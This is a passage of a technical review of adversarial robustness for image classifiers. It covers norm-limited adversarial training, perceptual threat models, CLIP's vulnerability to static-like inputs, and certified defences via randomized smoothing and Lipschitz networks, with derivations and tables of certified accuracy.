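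Three members of the team also classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record network. They got about 64% right on average, some 25 points less than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy under attack would be 79.5%.

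If people also correctly classified every attacked picture that the network did, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is suggestive, but it rests on three insiders and on perturbations computed to fool a network rather than people. The invalid pictures confirm that a limit of 8/255 on pictures this small allows changes that are far from imperceptible. The best published robustness results therefore concern a considerably stronger attacker than the one in the original proposal.

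### Perturbations measured in another norm

Adversarial training protects against perturbations in the set S in its formula, but an attacker may choose one outside S. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a test of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity limit. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under L0 attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them completely.

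Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy for this network even at an L2 norm of 4.5. Their gradient attack probably missed many errors, because the network had learned to round its inputs, which leaves little gradient to follow.

The researchers who ran the L2 and L0 tests said that the network had overfitted to the L-infinity norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue instead that the network did what it was trained to do, and that the best decision boundary is a different surface under different norms. They define the best boundary as the set of points equally far from both classes, and they prove the difference for two classes that form concentric spheres of radius r₁ and r₂.

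1. Under the L2 norm, the best border is the sphere halfway between the two.
2. Under the L-infinity norm, all points within a distance Δ of a given point form a cube. Rest such a cube on the inner sphere's north pole and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere.
3. The cube's centre is now equally far from both classes in L-infinity norm, so it lies on the L-infinity border.
4. The corners are at distance r₂ from the spheres' common centre, which gives
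$$(d-1)\,\Delta^2 + (r_1+2\Delta)^2 = r_2^2$$
5. As d grows, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because the corners of a cube in many dimensions stick out much further than its faces.

The cube's centre is directly above the pole, at a straight-line distance of Δ, so an L2 attacker has to move a point only that far. With radii of 1 and 3 and the dimension of a CIFAR-10 picture, the L2 border is 1 away from the inner sphere everywhere, while the L-infinity border comes within 0.05 of the sphere. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the L-infinity border comes within 0.007.

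From this, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single border can in general be the most robust under every norm. Their example shows only that choosing the L-infinity border can greatly reduce L2 robustness. A trainer could choose the halfway sphere instead without reducing the minimum L-infinity margin. An attacker needs to change each value by at least 1/√d, or 0.018, to cross that sphere, and the two classes are only twice that far apart in L-infinity norm, so no border can have a larger minimum margin in that norm.

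The L2 and L-infinity margins do conflict for two single points in a plane, at (0, 0) and (3, 1). A slanted line gives the best L2 margin, 1.58, and a vertical line gives the best L-infinity margin, 1.5. No border has both, but the vertical line still has an L2 margin of 1.5, so it loses only 0.08. Experiments are needed to find out how much a compromise loses for photographs.

Other defences for MNIST showed similar gaps. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell mention one that kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but 8% under L-infinity attacks. They also mention a variant of it that kept 39% under L2 attacks and 77% under L-infinity attacks.

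### Twenty-three kinds of perturbation

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) measures how far robustness to one kind of perturbation extends to others when a pretrained network is trained further on few pictures. The study used 40 pretrained networks and six small collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft and satellite images. All the further training was adversarial, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and a ten-step search. Half of it used the plain method of Mądry and colleagues, and half used TRADES, a loss that combines accuracy on the clean picture with a penalty for any difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked versions.

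The tests covered 23 kinds of perturbation, made up of 12 attacks (four in each of the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms) and 11 common corruptions such as snow, blur and compression. The four L-infinity attacks used the same limit as training, so the other 19 kinds were new to the networks.

The best network averaged about 66% accuracy over the six collections and five conditions: clean pictures, the three norms and the corruptions. On two of the collections, the best networks stayed above 80% in every condition. Networks that did well in one condition usually did well in the others. The average rank correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.8, and 0.6 for the smallest networks.

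Adjusting all the weights for 50 passes through the data gave a total score 53% higher than adjusting only the last layer. TRADES beat the plain method overall, and its advantage was larger in larger networks. The best starting point was a convolutional network (an older design that compares neighbouring pixels) pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs. Networks pretrained with adversarial training did better only when the further training was short or limited to the last layer.

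These results are much better than the collapse of the MNIST network would suggest, but the new attacks partly overlapped with the perturbations allowed in training. The L2 limit was 2. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture, changes each value by 1.3 brightness steps, well within the 4 steps allowed in training. The overlap is only partial because an attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Every network in the study had adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate its effect on robustness to snow or blur from that of pretraining.

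### Training against a measure of what people see

S can leave out changes that people overlook. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, the paper that compared LPIPS with people's judgments, proposes defining S by visibility instead of by a norm limit. The search may use any perturbation that keeps the picture within a set LPIPS distance of the original, including slight shifts of colour or shape that a norm limit would rule out. This is the closest existing method to training on "everything people cannot see".

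The paper tested the resulting networks on five kinds of attack, none of which they had trained on. It counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood all five, and by that measure accuracy was more than twice that of the next best network. This is good evidence that a broader S helps with unfamiliar attacks, although the accuracy itself may still be low.

The protection is limited by how well LPIPS matches what people can see. If LPIPS assigns a large distance to an invisible change, that change falls outside S and the network never trains on it.

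### Larger models that link pictures and text

Adversarial training already takes so much computation on CIFAR-10 that most large image models have been trained without it. They may not need it if training on hundreds of millions of varied, captioned pictures removes their weakness to adversarial perturbations by itself. Salvatore and colleagues examined this possibility for CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text.

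Their approach was to ask how large a part of the space of pictures a model assigns to a concept. For an ordinary classifier, they start from pure random static and change it step by step until the network is at least 90% sure that it shows, say, a cat. They repeat this from many starting points and measure in how many directions the resulting pictures vary:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

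Here λⱼ is the variance of the pictures along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the pictures vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the result is k. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class give about 10. The pictures that satisfied an ordinary network gave about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and they look like static to people. The figure was about 250 for the most robust networks. In the few classes where it was lowest, some pictures were recognisable as a deer, a dog or a horse.

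Despite its more varied training data, CLIP resembled the ordinary network and had not learned to reject static. Salvatore and colleagues required a match score of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a simple description. They still found pictures that met it in over 135,000 of 150,528 directions, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

They argue that this is the origin of adversarial examples, since a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture. Across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, a lower dimension was associated with higher accuracy under attack. But the two measurements partly measure the same thing. The search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident, so when a short move is enough, the resulting images keep the high dimension of the static. Comparing these images with real photographs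 also exaggerates the gap between networks and people. People would still accept a picture of a cat with any faint noise added, so their own region also extends in every direction, though not very far.

There is one small result for a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their record network, and it named 44% correctly, compared with 64% for the three people. Nobody had designed those perturbations to fool GPT-4, and the team doesn't report its score on the unaltered pictures, so the tiny size of the pictures may explain as much of the shortfall as the attack does. Neither this test nor the one on CLIP measures how often imperceptible changes designed to fool the vision-language models released since would succeed.

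## When does noise give a proof of robustness?

Random noise can give a proof of robustness, but only if the classifier also adds noise when it is in use and takes a vote over its answers to the noisy copies. The proof gives a certified radius, meaning that no perturbation shorter than this radius changes the classifier's answer. Unlike accuracy measured under attack, a certified radius can't fall when someone finds a better attack.

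### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, which they call the base classifier. To classify a picture, they add fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of it, let f label each copy, and return the most common label. The result is a new classifier g, the smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

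The proof applies to g, not f. Training f on noise does not by itself guarantee that f is robust, because an attacker can still find errors that random noise almost never hits. Those errors receive almost no votes, so they barely affect g.

Other defences had left noise on and voted, without a proof, and adaptive attacks defeated many of them. Two groups had proved guarantees for smoothing before 2019, but with smaller radii than the method deserves. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Let p be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and treat all other labels as one rival class. If p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

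$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With a sigma of 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The formula has the same form as the one for a linear classifier's margin under noise, but it holds for every base classifier.

The theorem doesn't require noise training, but in practice the method needs it. At a sigma of 0.25, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour picture has a typical length of 97, more than 160 times the radius in the example. A classifier trained only on clean photographs has never seen pictures like these, and its votes scatter. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for smoothing with uniform noise on CIFAR-10. Without noise training, the smoothed classifier was provably right on 10.2% of pictures, about the rate of guessing. With noise training, the figure was 69.8%. (These certificates have a radius of 0.5 in the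 L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

### Why a short perturbation can't change the vote

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B.

1. The noisy copies of a picture x form a bell-shaped cloud around x. After an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the noisy copies form an identical cloud around x + δ.
2. All we know about f is that it labels at least a share p of the first cloud A. We look for the classifier that fits this fact and gives the label A to as little of the second cloud as possible.
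3. At any point, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst classifier therefore uses the label A where this ratio is lowest, which is everything on the near side of a flat border at right angles to δ. For the near side to hold a share p of the first cloud, the border must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
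4. The second cloud is closer to that border by the length of δ. The share of it labelled A is
$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$
5. This is above one half exactly when the length of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), so up to that length A wins the vote even with the worst possible base classifier.

Step 3 uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart. In the example with p = 0.99, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce A's share from 99% to 87% at worst, and one of length 0.58 to 50%.

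Nobody can prove a larger radius from p and sigma alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same vote shares for which g changes its answer. But a particular smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate. They give an example with a single input value and a sigma of 1, where f is wrong between about −0.67 and 0.67 and right everywhere else. Around zero, just under half of the noisy copies get the wrong label, so the certified radius is close to zero, even though the right label wins the vote at every point on the line.

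### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the true vote shares of a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the label's true share, chosen so that the true share falls below p with a probability of at most 0.1%.
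4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Each certified radius therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large. Over 10,000 pictures, that could mean about ten such errors.

The number of copies matters a good deal at first. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the confidence limit is about 0.91, which gives a radius of 0.34 at a sigma of 0.25. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the limit is 0.989 and the radius is 0.57, close to the 0.58 that a limit of 0.99 would give.

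Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies agree, the lower confidence limit is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the permitted chance of error. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this limit is 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8 sigma.

| Sigma | Largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify | The same radius spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81 | 17.5 brightness steps per value |
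| 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.4 steps |
| 0.01 (about the limit of visibility) | 0.038 | 0.18 steps |
| 1/255 (one brightness step) | 0.015 | 0.07 steps |

Noise too faint to see certifies almost no robustness. Even if the base classifier never makes a mistake under the noise, as the last row assumes, the certificate only covers an attacker who changes at most 14 of the picture's 3,072 values by one step each.

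Using more copies barely increases the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 4 sigma takes about 220,000 copies, 5 sigma takes 24 million, and 6 sigma takes 7 billion. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to use heavier noise.

For everyday use, a classifier can vote over far fewer noisy copies and skip the certificate. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet picture. But a small vote is sometimes too close to decide, and their classifier abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just shorter than the certified radius, which may bring the vote shares so close to 50% that the classifier keeps abstaining, even though the proof still holds.

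### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise of the same sigma as in the vote.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided noise training by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. This design is called denoised smoothing. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the diffusion model and the ordinary classifier together can serve as the base classifier. The team ran the diffusion model for a single step. Running it for hundreds of steps, as a picture generator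 does, made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds a little new noise and destroys some of what was left of the picture.

The denoiser also makes mistakes that may mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, applied adversarial training to the noise. They drew random noise for each training picture, adjusted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the denoised pictures. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 54% with no further training, 59% after training on randomly noised and denoised pictures, and 64% when the noise was adjusted.

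The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with sigma in brackets.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (0.25) | 71.1% (0.25) | 74% (0.5) |
| 1 | 37% (0.5) | 54.3% (0.5) | 64% (0.5) |
| 2 | 19% (1) | 29.5% (1) | 40% (1) |
| 3 | 12% (1) | 13.1% (1) | 29% (1) |

(The sigmas in the last two columns follow from the accuracy on clean pictures, which differs for each sigma. For the radius of 2, Cohen and colleagues print a sigma of 0.5, but with 100,000 copies that sigma can't certify more than 1.9.)

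Part of the progress comes from larger models and more data. Carlini and colleagues use networks with over 850 million adjustable weights and classifiers trained on extra pictures. The 2025 figures come from only 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's own confidence to leave badly denoised pictures out of training. Jang claims the best results of any denoised smoothing method at every radius, but Hedayatnia and colleagues don't include the method in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether the 2025 figures are the best.

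On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5% in 2022, when Carlini and colleagues also trained the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8% with a smaller classifier. At a radius of 1, they reached 46.6%, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues.

One of the adversarial patterns that Sen and colleagues tested became visible at about 2 brightness steps per value, an L2 norm of about 3 on a 224 by 224 picture. A certificate covering all invisible perturbations of this kind would therefore need a radius close to 3. The best classifier in the table reaches that radius for 29% of photographs. Those certificates use noise with a sigma of 1, about a hundred times the rough limit of visibility.

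### What more noise costs

The certified radius grows with sigma only while the base classifier can still recognise the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with the denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues and 10,000 noisy copies per picture. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. At radius 0, the answer only has to be correct.

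| Sigma | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros come from the sampling cap, which is 3.2 sigma with 10,000 copies. No single sigma is best at every radius, so choosing one for each picture would help. But an attacker's perturbation might then change the choice, and the proof requires the same noise distribution around the original picture and the perturbed one (*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, 2025).

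Sun and colleagues solve this with a second smoothed classifier that chooses sigma and has its own certified radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, neither the choice of sigma nor the label can change, and the two chances of error add up. After further training, this version had 45.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 6.7% at a radius of 2. It covered a wider range of radii than any single sigma, but at a radius of 0.5 it did worse than a fixed sigma of either 0.25 or 0.5.

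### High dimensions and the L-infinity norm

A certificate in the L2 norm guarantees little against an attacker who may change every value slightly. As *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes, an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of values in the picture. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of 2.3 brightness steps per value on a CIFAR-10 picture, but only a third of a step on a 224 by 224 picture.

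A proof must hold to an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8 steps. At a radius of 1.75, the adaptive method of Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of pictures. Adversarial training reaches 73.7% accuracy under attack, but it gives no proof.

Other kinds of noise don't remove the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that for several families of noise, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise does about as well as any of them. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a similar limit for every noise distribution. To certify an L-infinity radius of ε for all base classifiers, the noise must have an average square that grows in proportion to dε² on 99% of the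 pixels. They conclude that in high enough dimensions the noise overwhelms the image.

That conclusion may be too strong for photographs. Cohen and colleagues argue that pictures with a higher resolution can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Protecting a 224 by 224 picture against changes of up to 8 steps per value would take a sigma of about 3.2 with 100,000 noisy copies. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 and reduces sigma to 0.46, which is what a CIFAR-10 picture would need for the same protection. So a higher resolution need not make the problem harder, but it makes it easier only if the fine detail helps to identify the object.

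Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* that even the L2 radius has an upper limit that falls in proportion to 1/√d. They raise this limit by dividing each picture into two smaller ones and smoothing these separately.

### The cost of computing it

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test pictures takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). Denoising adds more time. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on a faster processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

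Some recent methods try to avoid the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, then corrects its predictions using calibration pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise would spread through a locally linear version of the network. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best sampling method in its comparison. But a radius calculated for a linear approximation is proven for the real network only if the approximation's error has a proven limit, so this figure needs independent checking.

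### Rotations and other changes

The Gaussian certificate covers only small L2 perturbations. The slightly shifted and rotated pictures that Sharif and colleagues describe are much farther from the originals in L2 distance than any radius in the tables above.

Smoothing can handle rotation if the random changes are rotations. Suppose the classifier turns each copy by a random angle drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 99% of the copies get the same label. If an attacker first turns the picture by 5 degrees, every copy ends up 5 degrees further round, so the bell curve of angles shifts by 5 degrees. The theorem then applies with the angle as the only input, and rotations of up to about 23 degrees can't change the winning label. Because the angle is a single number, d is 1 and its square root doesn't weaken the guarantee.

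This argument doesn't hold exactly for real image files, because rotating a grid of pixels blends neighbouring values and cuts off corners. Rotating a picture twice therefore gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by the total angle, and a valid proof has to bound that difference too. A rotation certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture and then adds a small perturbation, unless the proof accounts for both together.

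Each kind of change needs its own proof because the argument compares the distribution of randomly altered copies of the original input with that of the attacked input. How much the two distributions overlap depends on both the attacker's change and the noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form for such guarantees, made up of a noise distribution, a measure of distance between the two distributions of copies, and a rule that turns the vote share into a permitted distance. Gaussian noise leads to an L2 radius, and Laplace noise to an L1 radius. The paper certifies classifiers against attackers who change some of the training labels, using random label flips as the noise.

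### Proofs that need no noise

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network gives the same answer for every input in a set. Cohen and colleagues divide the methods into exact and conservative ones. Exact methods treat the network as a system of equations and inequalities and determine whether any permitted perturbation changes the answer. As of 2019, exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

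Conservative methods either prove that no such perturbation exists or reach no conclusion, sometimes even when the network is robust. One kind computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value. These ranges can become much too wide because the method does not track how units depend on each other. For example, if a unit's value lies between 0 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but a calculation using only ranges gives anything from −1 to 1.

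Another conservative method limits how fast the network's output can change. If a two-class network's score f(x) changes by at most K times the distance the input moves, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the score's sign. Smoothing has such a limit too. Φ⁻¹ of the vote share p changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

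Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by that factor. Designers therefore build layers that preserve lengths exactly, so the product stays at 1. As *Lipschitz Thinking* explains, the network can then certify a picture in a single pass, with no sampling and no chance that the certificate is wrong.

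Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to 2 billion weights. On ImageNet, their network has 41.0% accuracy on clean pictures and 22.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier network of the same type. A second version, trained for a radius of 36/255 (0.14), reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. Smoothing certifies far more pictures at a radius of 1, but it needs thousands of passes per picture, and there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.
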